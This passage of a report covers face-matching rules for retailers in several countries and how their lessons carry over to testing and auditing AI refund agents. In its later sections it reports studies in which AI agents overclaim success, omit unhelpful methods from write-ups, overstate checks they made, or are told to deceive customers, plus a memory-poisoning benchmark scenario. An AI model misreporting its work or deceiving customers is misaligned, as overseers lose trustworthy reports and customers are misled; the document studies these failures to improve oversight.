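New Zealand has the most specific law now in force for shops. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to existing ones since 3 August 2026. A retailer may collect faces for matching only if the matching is effective, a less intrusive method would not work as well, reasonable safeguards are in place and the intrusion is proportionate. The retailer must also consider the cultural effects on Māori.

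New Zealand and Australia treat alternatives to face matching differently. In New Zealand, an alternative rules out face matching only if it would achieve the purpose "as effectively". In Australia, the OAIC says a retailer may have to consider an alternative seriously even if it is less effective. Kmart argued for something close to the New Zealand test, so its refund-fraud system might have done better there on this point, though it could still have failed on proportionality.

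A New Zealand retailer that can't yet show that face matching is effective may run a trial of up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. The trial needs safeguards from the first day. The Foodstuffs North Island trial, which took place before the code existed, lasted seven months and would now need an extension.

Most of the detail about errors is advice. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Checklist* (2025) calls human review "essential" for watchlists and recommends audits, suitable thresholds and staff equipped to challenge a result. It gives a two-person check as one example of how to reduce bias. But the Office explains that the code requires deployers, before collecting anything, to adopt any safeguard that is reasonable in the circumstances. A large supermarket chain would find it hard to argue that checking a match before ejecting someone was unreasonable, so for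 such a retailer the advice on human review is close to a duty.

After the Foodstuffs inquiry, the Commissioner also set expectations for what happens after an alert. Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified* lists proportionate action, regular audits, objective criteria for approaching someone, and a clear procedure for removing people from the watchlist.

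### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no specific law on face matching in shops. Retailers and vendors must follow the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. Before using face matching on the public, they normally need a written impact assessment and a legal justification for handling biometric data, such as preventing crime. They must also keep personal data accurate, and correct or erase errors without delay. That duty covers false accusations as well as misidentifications, including watchlist entries like the one that got Byron Long thrown out of B&M.

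People can ask for their data, object to its use and have mistakes corrected. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and respond without undue delay. Another rule restricts significant decisions based on biometric data when no person was meaningfully involved. Having an employee eject everyone the software flags may not count as meaningful involvement, though it is unclear whether telling someone to leave a shop is a significant enough decision for the rule to apply.

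In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the government's commitment in November to a code for the commercial sector, alongside legislation on police and other public services. The Commissioner also asked how businesses' compliance would be enforced, which the government had not explained.

The EU's AI Act covers shop watchlists as "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people, typically at a distance, without their active involvement. The Act bans most live use by police in public places, but classes use by shops as high-risk. That classification does not make a shop's use legal, because the retailer also needs permission under data protection law.

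The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. On that timetable, the rules do not bind retailers yet.

Under these rules, a deployer would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it had reason to think the system endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities.

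Under the Act's most distinctive rule, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The second reviewer therefore cannot simply copy the first. The system would also have to log who made the checks, so an investigator could see whether the same two employees had approved hundreds of matches within seconds of each other. The rule would not help people whose watchlist entry is false.

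### How the duties compare

In this table, "duty" means a legal obligation and "advice" means a regulator's recommendation. The duties in the Rite Aid column bind only Rite Aid, and those in the EU column are not due to apply until December 2027.

| | Rite Aid order | Australia | New Zealand | Britain | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Duty: before use and yearly, in realistic conditions | Duty: reasonable steps on accuracy. Advice: trial and regular tests | Duty: system must be effective. Advice: test before use, then audit | Duty: assess risks before use | Duty: mostly on the vendor; deployer monitors use |
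| Watchlist quality | Duty: reasonable basis for entries; monthly review | Duty: reasonable steps on accuracy. Advice: keep the list up to date | Duty: reasonable steps on accuracy. Advice: clear evidence and good images | Duty: accurate data; prompt correction | Duty: suitable input data, which may not include the watchlist |
| Human review | Duty: yearly training in judging matches | Advice: verify matches | Advice: essential for watchlists | Duty: meaningful involvement in significant decisions, with exceptions | Duty: two separate checks |
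| Outcome records | Duty: decisions on errors and actions, for each alert | Advice: records of use; process for false positives | Advice: audits to find and fix errors | Duty: be able to show compliance | Duty: keep logs for six months |
| Notice | Duty: signs, plus personal notice of enrolment and action | Duty: reasonable steps to tell everyone scanned | Duty: reasonable steps to give clear notice before or during scanning, with exceptions | Duty: clear information about data use | Duty: tell people subject to decisions |
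| Redress | Duty: investigate and answer complaints by a deadline | Duty: access and correction | Duty: access, and reasonable steps to correct errors | Duty: access, correction and complaints process | Duty: explain significant decisions |
| Stopping | Duty: stop if evidence is lacking or serious risks remain | Advice: regularly review whether use is still necessary | Duty: no collection unless effective and proportionate | Duty: stop if use is unlawful | Duty: suspend if people's safety or rights are at risk |

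Only the Rite Aid order expressly requires a record of what happened after each alert. Elsewhere, a retailer could follow most of the specific rules and still not know how many innocent people its staff had stopped.

### Do the rules account for safety and cost?

Retailers' strongest argument is that face matching protects staff. Carolyn Young, chief executive of the trade association Retail NZ, says in a statement published by Scoop that it could help keep workers safe and reduce crime. New Zealand's code gives weight to this argument by setting a lower bar for public benefits than for private ones. Safety is mainly a public benefit, so it only has to outweigh the privacy risk, but lower theft losses mainly benefit the retailer and must outweigh that risk "to a substantial degree".

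The Office of the Privacy Commissioner applies this test to an imaginary shop and concludes that the shop could put violent people and those who repeatedly steal expensive goods on its watchlist, but not people accused of a single minor theft. The woman Home Bargains put on a watchlist over paracetamol worth less than £1 would probably not meet the test, unless the shop had evidence of other incidents.

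The regulators also make some allowance for cost. The OAIC lets a retailer cover similar stores in one assessment if it records why they are similar enough. IAPP reports that New Zealand's Commissioner does not expect every business to run a trial like Foodstuffs'. The imaginary shop relies partly on results from comparable retailers and on the vendor's accuracy figures. This is much cheaper than a trial but provides much weaker evidence, because the comparisons in the published trials are unreliable and the vendor's figures come from other cameras and customers. The Commissioner's office also asks for "thorough testing" before use but doesn't explain how much testing is enough.

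Neither regulator accepts low cost alone as a justification. The OAIC says that being affordable or convenient does not make a system necessary. A shop that chose face matching only because guards cost more would therefore have a weak case.

### Why the rules may not prevent wrongful accusations

Enforcement tends to come late or to be mild. The FTC imposed its ban after Rite Aid had given up the technology, and the order includes no compensation for wrongly accused customers. Britain's regulator closed the Facewatch case without a fine, although the law allows penalties of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In New Zealand, Biometric Update reported in 2024 that the highest fine under the Privacy Act was about NZ$10,000, far less than a supermarket chain would spend on cameras. People there can also claim damages, but Te Ani Solomon's claim shows how slow that can be. Closing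 a case early can make sense if a company fixes the problem, because a long dispute may leave the old system running. Early closure is harder to defend when outsiders can't check the changes, as with Facewatch.

A company can also meet many of these duties only on paper, by writing a risk assessment without testing anything or logging two approvals from employees who barely looked at the faces. The Rite Aid order is stricter about data security than about false alerts. An independent assessor must check the security programme and may not rely mainly on what managers say, but the order requires no such assessor for the biometric programme. Instead, Rite Aid's chief executive or another senior manager must certify compliance each year, and the FTC can demand records or send people posing as customers.

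Detailed duties do little unless someone checks that the company follows them, and there was reason to doubt that Rite Aid would monitor its own compliance. The FTC alleged that the company had already broken a 2010 data security order by failing to oversee its service providers properly.

Small retailers depend on vendors for almost everything, but the OAIC says that a retailer remains responsible for a system that another company runs. It says the retailer should ask for documents and include audit rights in the contract. The Rite Aid order similarly requires contracts that give the company all the information it needs for its risk assessment. A national chain can insist on such terms, but a corner shop will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Australia's Privacy Act doesn't cover many small shops, because it generally exempts businesses with a yearly turnover of A$3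 million or less.

A single shop also gets too few alerts to measure its error rate precisely. At the average rate in the Foodstuffs North Island trial, a store would get about 120 alerts a year. If 6 were wrong, the shop's estimate would be 5%, but the true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The shop couldn't reliably compare error rates between groups of customers.

The EU's approach suits small shops better, because it makes the vendor responsible for testing the product and disclosing its accuracy before sale. According to the Act's preamble, the two people who verify a match may work for different organisations, so a shop with one employee on duty could use a reviewer at the vendor. But the vendor can't see whether the employee then approaches the right customer. Even the smallest shop would have to record that and report it to the vendor, so the vendor could combine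 it with results from other shops.

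## Which lessons carry over to AI agents?

An online retailer might let an AI agent handle refund claims. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the agent looks up the order and the courier's delivery record, checks the customer's earlier refunds and compares the claim with the retailer's policy. It then pays or refuses the refund and writes a case file explaining why. If it concludes that the customer is cheating, it can also block their account from placing orders or claiming refunds.

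The retailer is hypothetical, but its problem is much like that of Kmart, which used face matching to combat refund fraud. If the agent restricts an honest customer's account, that customer has also been wrongly accused, even if nobody meets them in person.

### How an alert differs from an agent's action

| | Face alert in a shop | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | An employee, after looking at the match | The agent, unless the retailer requires approval |
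| How many steps come first? | Few: enrolment, a comparison, an employee's check | Many: several lookups, a judgement, a written explanation |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not an ejection | Usually the restriction, but not always its consequences |
| Does anyone learn it was wrong? | Only if the customer complains and someone traces the cause | Only if the customer disputes a plausible explanation |
| How far does one fault spread? | A false entry follows one person into many shops; a bad threshold affects every visitor | A bad rule affects every customer whose claim fits it |

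The number of steps matters because each one can go wrong. Suppose that handling a claim takes eight steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently:

chance of no mistake = 0.99^8 ≈ 92%

With 2,000 claims a month, the agent would make at least one mistake on about 155. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and the agent might notice and correct others. But after an early mistake, every later step can look sound. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a customer-support task with two lookalike accounts, where the agent must act on the right one. A refund agent that opened the wrong account could read its history accurately, apply the policy correctly and still restrict a customer who had never made a claim.

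A refund agent's actions are easier to undo. An employee can lift a restriction in seconds, whereas nobody can undo a customer being thrown out of a shop in front of the neighbours. But before the restriction is lifted, the customer may miss a return deadline, or the retailer may send the case file to someone else.

Customers may also be less likely to complain. In another task from the same benchmark, company policy rules out a refund, but the agent is instructed never to admit this and to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. A customer who believes this will wait instead of complaining, so the problem won't appear in the retailer's complaint records.

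One fault can spread through an agent's memory as well as its instructions. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests what happens when agents carry wrong lessons into later cases. In one scenario, a forum post claims that customers who have a return rate above 15% and ask for a refund without returning anything are always trying to get free goods. If the refund agent adopted that as a rule and 5% of the 2,000 monthly claims matched it, the agent would refuse 100 customers a month. Some would be honest people who return a lot because they buy shoes in two sizes, and whose parcel then went missing.

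### Facewatch's police alerts and case files

Some shop systems are also moving towards faster action and written cases. In June 2026, Facewatch announced a platform that would combine face matching with incident reports, case management and evidence for police. It would also alert police when someone categorised as a serious offender entered a participating shop. Salivio (2026), in *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts*, reports that officers would get the alert within four seconds on average. In January, Facewatch's alerts took nine seconds on average, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*.

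Only the alerts to shops are clearly in routine use. The case-file software, Facewatch Live, has been in beta testing since 23 October 2026, according to SmarterArticles. It compiles incident reports, CCTV footage and witness statements into files for participating police forces, which Facewatch declined to name. Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) describes the software as already rolling out.

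Facewatch promised the police alert for autumn, after tests with existing retail partners, and SmarterArticles calls it a pilot. But neither Facewatch nor any police force appears to have confirmed that officers now receive these alerts.

Facewatch says that a person checks alerts to shops before they go out, and a shop employee then checks them again. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether anyone checks the police alert first. If someone does, and the four seconds include that check, the reviewer has less than four seconds to compare two faces. Either way, an alert that reaches police so quickly goes out before the shop employee can check it, and only that employee can look at the visitor in person. Officers would still decide whether to come and what to do.

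The extra speed seems to bring little benefit. Police usually take minutes to arrive, so a careful 30-second check would hardly delay them, and staff could still get an immediate warning about someone with a history of violence. Charlie Whelton of the civil liberties group Liberty also points out that entering a shop is not illegal, even for someone previously caught shoplifting.

The case files could help some innocent people. A police officer might examine an accusation that only a shop had judged, and Facewatch deletes incidents if the authorities find no crime. But a file can also make a weak accusation look strong. A file on Byron Long, the man falsely accused at B&M, could have held a signed report, clear pictures of his face and a correct match from his next visit. An officer would have had to see the footage of him paying to know the report was false. Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch's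 director, expects images to reach police with little context. Witness statements would add some context, but only from the accuser.

Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, says that retailers who control their own data miss more than half of all alerts, because those alerts result from incidents in other stores. So in most cases, the shop that receives an alert has no first-hand knowledge of the alleged offence. More businesses will soon be able to file reports. *Forecourt Eye gives UK sites free crime-reporting access* (Salivio, 2026) describes a partnership with Facewatch that will give over 2,000 filling stations free access to a crime-reporting platform.

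Facewatch's software assembles what people have reported, but the refund agent would write the accusation itself, judge it and act on it.

### Lessons that transfer

**Local testing.** The base-rate arithmetic for shop alerts applies to the refund agent unchanged. Suppose that 2% of the 2,000 monthly claims are fraudulent, and that the agent flags 80% of these but also 2% of the honest ones:

- fraudulent claims flagged = 40 × 0.80 = 32
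- honest claims flagged = 1,960 × 0.02 ≈ 39

Only about 45% of the flagged customers would be cheats. To find its real figures, the retailer needs to test the agent with its own refund policy, order system and courier data, which the vendor's tests won't have included.

The retailer needs to record whether each refusal or restriction proved right, using later evidence such as the courier finding the parcel in a depot. If it counted refusals as prevented fraud, as Kmart did, its agent would look more successful each time it turned away an honest customer.

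The refund agent needs one named person at the retailer who has to find the cause of an error and get it fixed, whoever made the mistake. A wrongful restriction might come from the model, the software around it, the refund policy or the courier's data, and a different company or team may control each. Facewatch was legally responsible for its watchlist, but that didn't help Warren Rajah, because the company can't manage a supermarket's staff.

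**Redress.** Customers need to know that the retailer has restricted their account, what evidence it relied on, and how to reach someone who can lift the restriction. This should be easier than in a shop because the retailer knows who its customers are, so nobody should have to send in a passport to find out what happened. When the retailer discovers a bad rule, it can also contact everyone the rule affected, which a shop can rarely do with people it has ejected.

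### What has to change

A shop can reduce false alerts by raising one threshold. Agents make many kinds of error, so no single setting reduces them all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks customer-service agents for cancelling things without the customer's consent, accepting weak proof of identity, exposing other customers' data, and bending the rules for customers who appeal to emotion or threaten to complain. If the retailer made its refund agent demand stronger evidence before refusing a claim, the agent would probably accuse fewer honest customers and pay more dishonest ones, but it would be no better at checking identities or opening the right account.

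An agent can also complete a task without taking the required steps. For example, it might correctly open a dispute about a bank payment without explaining the customer's rights. The retailer therefore needs separate measures and limits for different errors. *CXBench* (2026) checks both task completion and required steps in 120 customer-service tasks from regulated fields such as banking and insurance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also reports each measure separately instead of combining them into one score.

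Human review also changes. An employee who checks a face alert can compare both faces, but someone who reads the refund agent's case file sees only the evidence the agent selected, presented as an argument for the action it proposes. This adds to the ordinary risk of automation bias, so the reviewer needs access to the order and delivery records themselves.

Agents also have advantages for oversight, because a deployer can replay whole cases. A shop can rerun saved images through its face-matching software, but it can't rerun a guard's conversation with a customer. A retailer that uses an agent to handle refunds can save a claim with everything the agent saw and repeat the case a hundred times, or run last year's claims through a new version of the agent overnight, without restricting anyone's account. The same agent may respond differently each time, so one replay without errors doesn't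 prove that the original decision was sound.

Software can also log every lookup, message and account change automatically. Such a log would have fewer gaps than Rite Aid's records, which employees had to fill in. It would show, for example, that an agent restricted an account at 14:02 after reading three records, but not whether the customer was honest.

### Why an agent's own report is not enough

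Tests published in 2026 give strong reasons not to rely on an agent's own report of how each case went.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' reports on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, with the state of the apps' databases. Agents that explicitly reported whether they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Some had looked up information, changed nothing and then reported the job done. A refund agent that did this would write "refund paid" in the case file without paying the customer.

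AI agents doing technical work also report success when they have failed. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents making a single attempt at design tasks claimed to have finished 153 times out of 156, and about 64% of those claims were right. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one agent judged itself successful every time, but manual checks confirmed only 57% of those successes. That was a particularly bad case, and the gap was smaller for an agent designed for those tasks.

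A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training AI models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made their results look better. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. A refund case file would mislead in the same way if it accurately listed a customer's five earlier claims but left out the courier's admission that it had lost all five parcels.

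Developers acknowledge the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic now measures false claims of completion and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it has found in coding work. It also cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes found, not 23% of all sessions.

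A second AI model may not be much help in judging the first one's work if it is given the same report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* finds that AI judges took confident wording, or a long and complicated series of actions, as evidence of success. A detector trained on the sequence of actions did much better on the AppWorld benchmark. Given one false success and one other run, it would rank the false success as more suspicious about 95% of the time. This is a good reason to keep detailed logs, even though a person can't read them all.

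Asking an agent to report more often doesn't necessarily help either. In a test described in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a setup that required agents to mark their progress completed tasks at a rate 13 percentage points lower than one that didn't. The two setups also ended tasks differently, so the reporting may not have caused the whole difference.

The retailer should therefore take its outcome records from sources that the agent can't edit: the payment system, the account database, the courier and the result of any later dispute. The agent's case file is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent wrote that the courier confirmed delivery but the log contains no request to the courier, the retailer has found an error without contacting the customer.

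### Can an old matching tool teach us about current agents?

Rite Aid's software, which it stopped using in 2020, only compared faces. It couldn't notice that someone enrolled in the Bronx was unlikely to be in Los Angeles a dozen times a day. A current agent probably could, and it could also look up a till record or ask the customer a question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. One could argue that lessons from a crude product that its owner neglected will soon be irrelevant to agents, if they aren't already.

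The objection is right that numbers don't carry over. The retailer can't use Rite Aid's false alerts, or even the 69% of alerts that staff confirmed in New Zealand, to estimate how often its refund agent will be wrong. Remedies specific to faces, such as better lighting, don't transfer either. Some of the evidence about agents is also ageing, because *Done Is Not Correct* tested models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 that are well behind the best current ones. An agent might already accuse fewer honest customers than the employees it replaces, and a retailer that refused to consider this could protect its customers less well.

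But the objection is much weaker against the lessons about deployers. Rite Aid allegedly didn't measure its errors during the pilot and kept bad entries active after staff had reported them, and better software would not have prevented either failure. In the recent British cases, Long, Danielle Horan and Rajah were all thrown out in 2025 or 2026, apparently without any wrong match by the software. More capable models also still write misleading reports. When Epoch AI gave its task to the newer GPT-6 Astra, the model scored higher by partly rebuilding a published method but didn't mention this in its write-up.

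A capable agent could have cleared Long by comparing the accusation with the footage of him paying for his cat treats. But B&M would have had to give the agent the footage and ask it to check whether the report from B&M's own employee was true.

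## How should a deployer test an agent before and during use?

Before the online retailer lets its refund agent refuse claims or restrict accounts, it needs to know how often the agent would do this to honest customers. Rite Aid allegedly never measured false alerts in its pilot, so it could not learn from the pilot how often its system would wrongly flag people. The retailer can test the agent on old claims, then on live claims without letting it act, and then let it decide a few live claims.

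### What counts as a harmful error?

The retailer has to define each error precisely enough that two people checking the same claim would usually agree. The worst errors are refusing an honest claim and restricting an honest customer's account. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which examines automatic graders of agents, sets eight rules for a similar refund agent, and these suggest other errors to define. For example, the agent must verify the customer's identity before acting on an order, and must refund exactly the authorised amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service test that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used.

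The retailer should also set the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error before it sees any results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves. A limit of 1% may sound strict, but with 1,960 honest claims a month it would allow about 20 wrongful refusals. If the agent also refused 32 of the 40 fraudulent claims, then

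share of refused customers who are honest = 20 ÷ (20 + 32) ≈ 38%

With a limit of 0.1%, the agent would refuse at most about 2 honest customers a month, or 6% of everyone it refused. The retailer might therefore accept a limit of 1% for unnecessary requests for more evidence, which take an honest customer a few minutes to answer, but require 0.1% for refusals and restrictions. It should also measure how often its present staff refuse honest claims, because an agent that exceeds the limit could still refuse them less often than the staff do.

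### Building the test from past claims

The retailer can take a random sample of last year's claims, give the agent only what staff knew at the time, and see what it would have done. Someone has to remove any later note that gives away the answer, such as one saying the courier found the parcel. The sample should include customers with almost no order history. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public services, warns that good behaviour with full records does not show how an agent will behave with sparse ones.

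Establishing the right answers is harder. Someone has to find out what really happened, for example from the courier's investigation, the outcome of a bank dispute or a parcel that turned up later. The retailer can't just use its staff's old decisions, because an agent that repeated all their mistakes would then get a perfect score. Refused claims will need the most work, because perhaps nobody looked into them afterwards. Even published tests contain wrong answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a check that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a widely used customer-service benchmark. If nobody can establish the truth about a claim, the retailer should report it as unknown, because leaving such claims out would probably make the test too easy.

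The deployer should test the agent in a copy of the retailer's systems, where it can't move money or message customers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends testing whole tasks this way, because failures are far cheaper to fix there than in live use.

Each claim needs several runs, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts, but it completed only 47% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. A refund agent that varied as much as Kimi-K3 might pay one customer and refuse another with an identical claim.

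When the retailer finds mistakes, it will probably adjust the agent's instructions. It then needs fresh claims to show that the adjusted agent is good enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records. They used half the questions to choose how confident an agent had to be for its answer to skip human review, then tested that rule, unchanged, on the other half. A rule passed only if its reliability was above the target even after allowing for chance.

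When Chatrath and colleagues chose rules that only just met the target on the first half, 46% passed on the second. When they aimed five percentage points above the target, 95% passed. The retailer should likewise aim for fewer errors than its limit allows while it is adjusting the agent. The pass rates depend on the researchers' assumption that people would get 90% of the remaining answers right when reviewing them, as the researchers did not measure this.

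### How many claims are enough?

Suppose that the agent makes no harmful errors in *n* independent honest claims. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, because a complication that a surgeon has never seen may still be fairly common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. About 300 cases without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%.

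Only honest claims count towards *n*, because the agent can't wrongly accuse a fraudster. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its analysis mistakenly counted all 271 test items instead of the 209 in which the error could occur, which gave a limit of 1.4% instead of 1.8%. If half of the retailer's 300 test claims were fraudulent, a test with no wrongful accusations would support a limit of 2%, not 1%.

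If errors do appear, the retailer needs more claims to support the same limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the numbers for a limit of 5% with 90% confidence, where the minimum rises from 45 cases with no failures to 132 with three. For 95% confidence and the retailer's limits, the approximate numbers are:

| Errors found | Honest claims needed for "below 1%" | Honest claims needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
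| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,800 |

A larger test can be better than the smallest one because it can be less likely to fail a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 0.25%, well within the 1% limit, would fail a 300-claim test that allows no errors about 53% of the time. If the retailer used 775 claims and allowed up to three errors, the same agent would pass about 87% of the time. The retailer has to choose the number of claims and allowed errors in advance. If it keeps adding claims until the result looks good, it can no longer be 95% confident that the agent is within the limit.

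An average can also hide a group of customers whom the agent treats badly. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test on insurance claims, Kimi-K2.6 made the right payout decision on 87% of car claims but only 70% of medical ones. Suppose 60 of the retailer's 300 clean claims came from people in blocks of flats, where neighbours often take in parcels. The result supports a limit of 1% for customers overall, but 5% (3 ÷ 60) for people in flats. To support a 1% limit for people in flats, the retailer needs about 300 clean claims from them.

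Testing several groups requires even more claims per group, because each test is another chance to pass an agent that should fail. *RubricWorld* (2026) deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% risk equally among the tests. With four groups and a limit of 1%, each group would need about 440 clean claims. If a group has too few claims to support the limit even with a perfect result, the retailer should record that it could not test the agent on that group, not that the agent passed.

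Related claims provide less evidence than independent ones. Running 30 claims ten times each gives 300 results, but they cover only 30 situations. Chatrath and colleagues therefore keep repeated runs of a case together when they calculate reliability, and recommend doing the same for cases from one customer. If the retailer's 300 claims came from 100 customers with three claims each, they would provide as much evidence as between 100 and 300 independent claims, depending on how similarly the agent treated each customer's claims. In the worst case, a test with no errors would only support the conclusion that the error rate is below 3%.

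### Running the agent without letting it act

Old claims can't show whether the agent will cope with this month's customers or a courier website that keeps timing out. To test this, the retailer can give the agent live claims and record its decisions while staff continue to handle the claims as before. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a system in its intended setting without affecting patient care or the organisation's work.

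*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in Britain's National Health Service in which radiologists could not see the software's results and so could not be swayed by them. The hospital trust used the trial to choose settings and prepare its safety documents. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a less strict arrangement for checking shipping documents. The system supplied reference answers, but human auditors still reviewed every case, and their decisions became the correct answers for later tests. Because of automation bias, the retailer should hide the refund agent's decisions from the staff handling the claims.

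Afterwards, someone should investigate every claim where the agent and the staff disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed, because both might refuse an honest customer for the same reason. For example, a courier might have scanned a parcel as delivered and then left it in the van.

At 1,960 honest claims a month, the retailer would receive 300 in about five days and 3,000 in about seven weeks, though finding out what happened to the parcels may take longer. The run can also uncover work that the records leave out. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) says such runs reveal missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without recording them.

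A silent run can't test a real conversation, because no customer will reply when the agent asks for a photo of the doorstep. There is also no agreed way to conduct a silent run. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers found huge variation in how medical silent trials were run and what they measured.

The retailer should then start with a small share of claims and limited powers. For example, the agent could pay small refunds while staff still decided every refusal. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which results would end such a rollout. Many companies already restrict their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found teams giving agents read-only access or requiring human approval at critical steps. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*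 (2026) reports that in that survey of 306 practitioners, 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Agents have improved since, but a company using one for the first time still has no error rate from its own operations to rely on.

### How soon does a test go out of date?

A test measures one version of the agent on one mix of claims. According to *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, a hospital should consider retesting an agent when its model, instructions, knowledge sources, interfaces or permissions change. The retailer should also consider retesting when its customers change, such as during the Christmas rush or after expansion into a new country. Chatrath and colleagues point out that some changes need less work. If the retailer only tightens its limit, it can recalculate from the old results. If it redefines an error, it can re-mark saved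 runs that contain the necessary details.

Retesting only after known changes isn't enough, because an agent can change without the deployer noticing. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video, using 2,611 interviews that reviewers scored between March and August 2026. The largest improvement came in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded change to the live agent. The company may have changed something without logging it, the vendor may have updated the model under the same name, or the applicants may have been different.

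Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a test, the company could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it did around the largest recorded update. Their range is 1 to 21 weeks, and the estimate comes from a single agent whose scores changed in a few jumps. The refund agent's retailer can't just rely on the five-week figure, but it could test monthly at first and adjust the interval once it has seen how much the results change.

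An update can also improve one part of an agent's performance and worsen another. After the interview agent's April update, its overall score rose, but the share of interviews with a critical failure also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording system may explain some of that increase. The retailer should still rerun the whole test after an update, not only the part the update was meant to fix.

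### Checking decisions that nobody questioned

Once the agent is in use, complaints will reveal only some of its errors, and automatic graders may miss most of the others. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an automatic grader with human reviewers on an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch, the grader caught 2 of the 9 error patterns that the reviewers found. In another, it flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

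The retailer should therefore investigate a random sample of decisions that neither customers nor staff have questioned. With about 50 refusals a month, it could check them all and sample just the payments. A larger retailer with 5,000 unquestioned refusals a month might sample 200. If 10 were wrong, it would estimate that 5% of those refusals, or 250 a month, were wrongful, though the true number could plausibly be from about 120 to 450.

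A deployer should have two reviewers score some of the same audited cases. In Zhang and Esposito's study, one reviewer scored the same batches of interviews much more severely than another. When the stricter reviewer joined, the average score stayed flat even though the agent was improving. Because both had scored some of the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could correct for the difference. They also compared the scores with support requests. Those about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems, which made it more likely that the improvement was real.

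Auditors also need to check whether the agent looked at the evidence it mentions. In one example from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, chosen for its clarity, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files in a security audit, found none of the four planted defects and overstated what it had checked. The refund agent's log should show which delivery records it opened. The retailer's own outcome record for each refusal should show who checked it and what evidence they used.

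A retailer can run simple automatic checks every day to flag a refund larger than the order, a delivery date earlier than the dispatch date, a second refusal of the same customer, or a depot that accounts for a fifth of all refusals. Rite Aid had similar clues in its alerts from distant cities. The retailer can then investigate the flagged cases, which may or may not be errors.

When someone finds a wrongful refusal, they should search the log for others with the same cause. Suppose a courier's scanner marked 80 parcels as delivered while they were still on a van. The agent may have refused a dozen of the customers waiting for those parcels, only one of whom complained. The retailer should correct all the refusals and stop the agent from relying on that scanner's data until the courier fixes the scanner.

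### What should the vendor provide?
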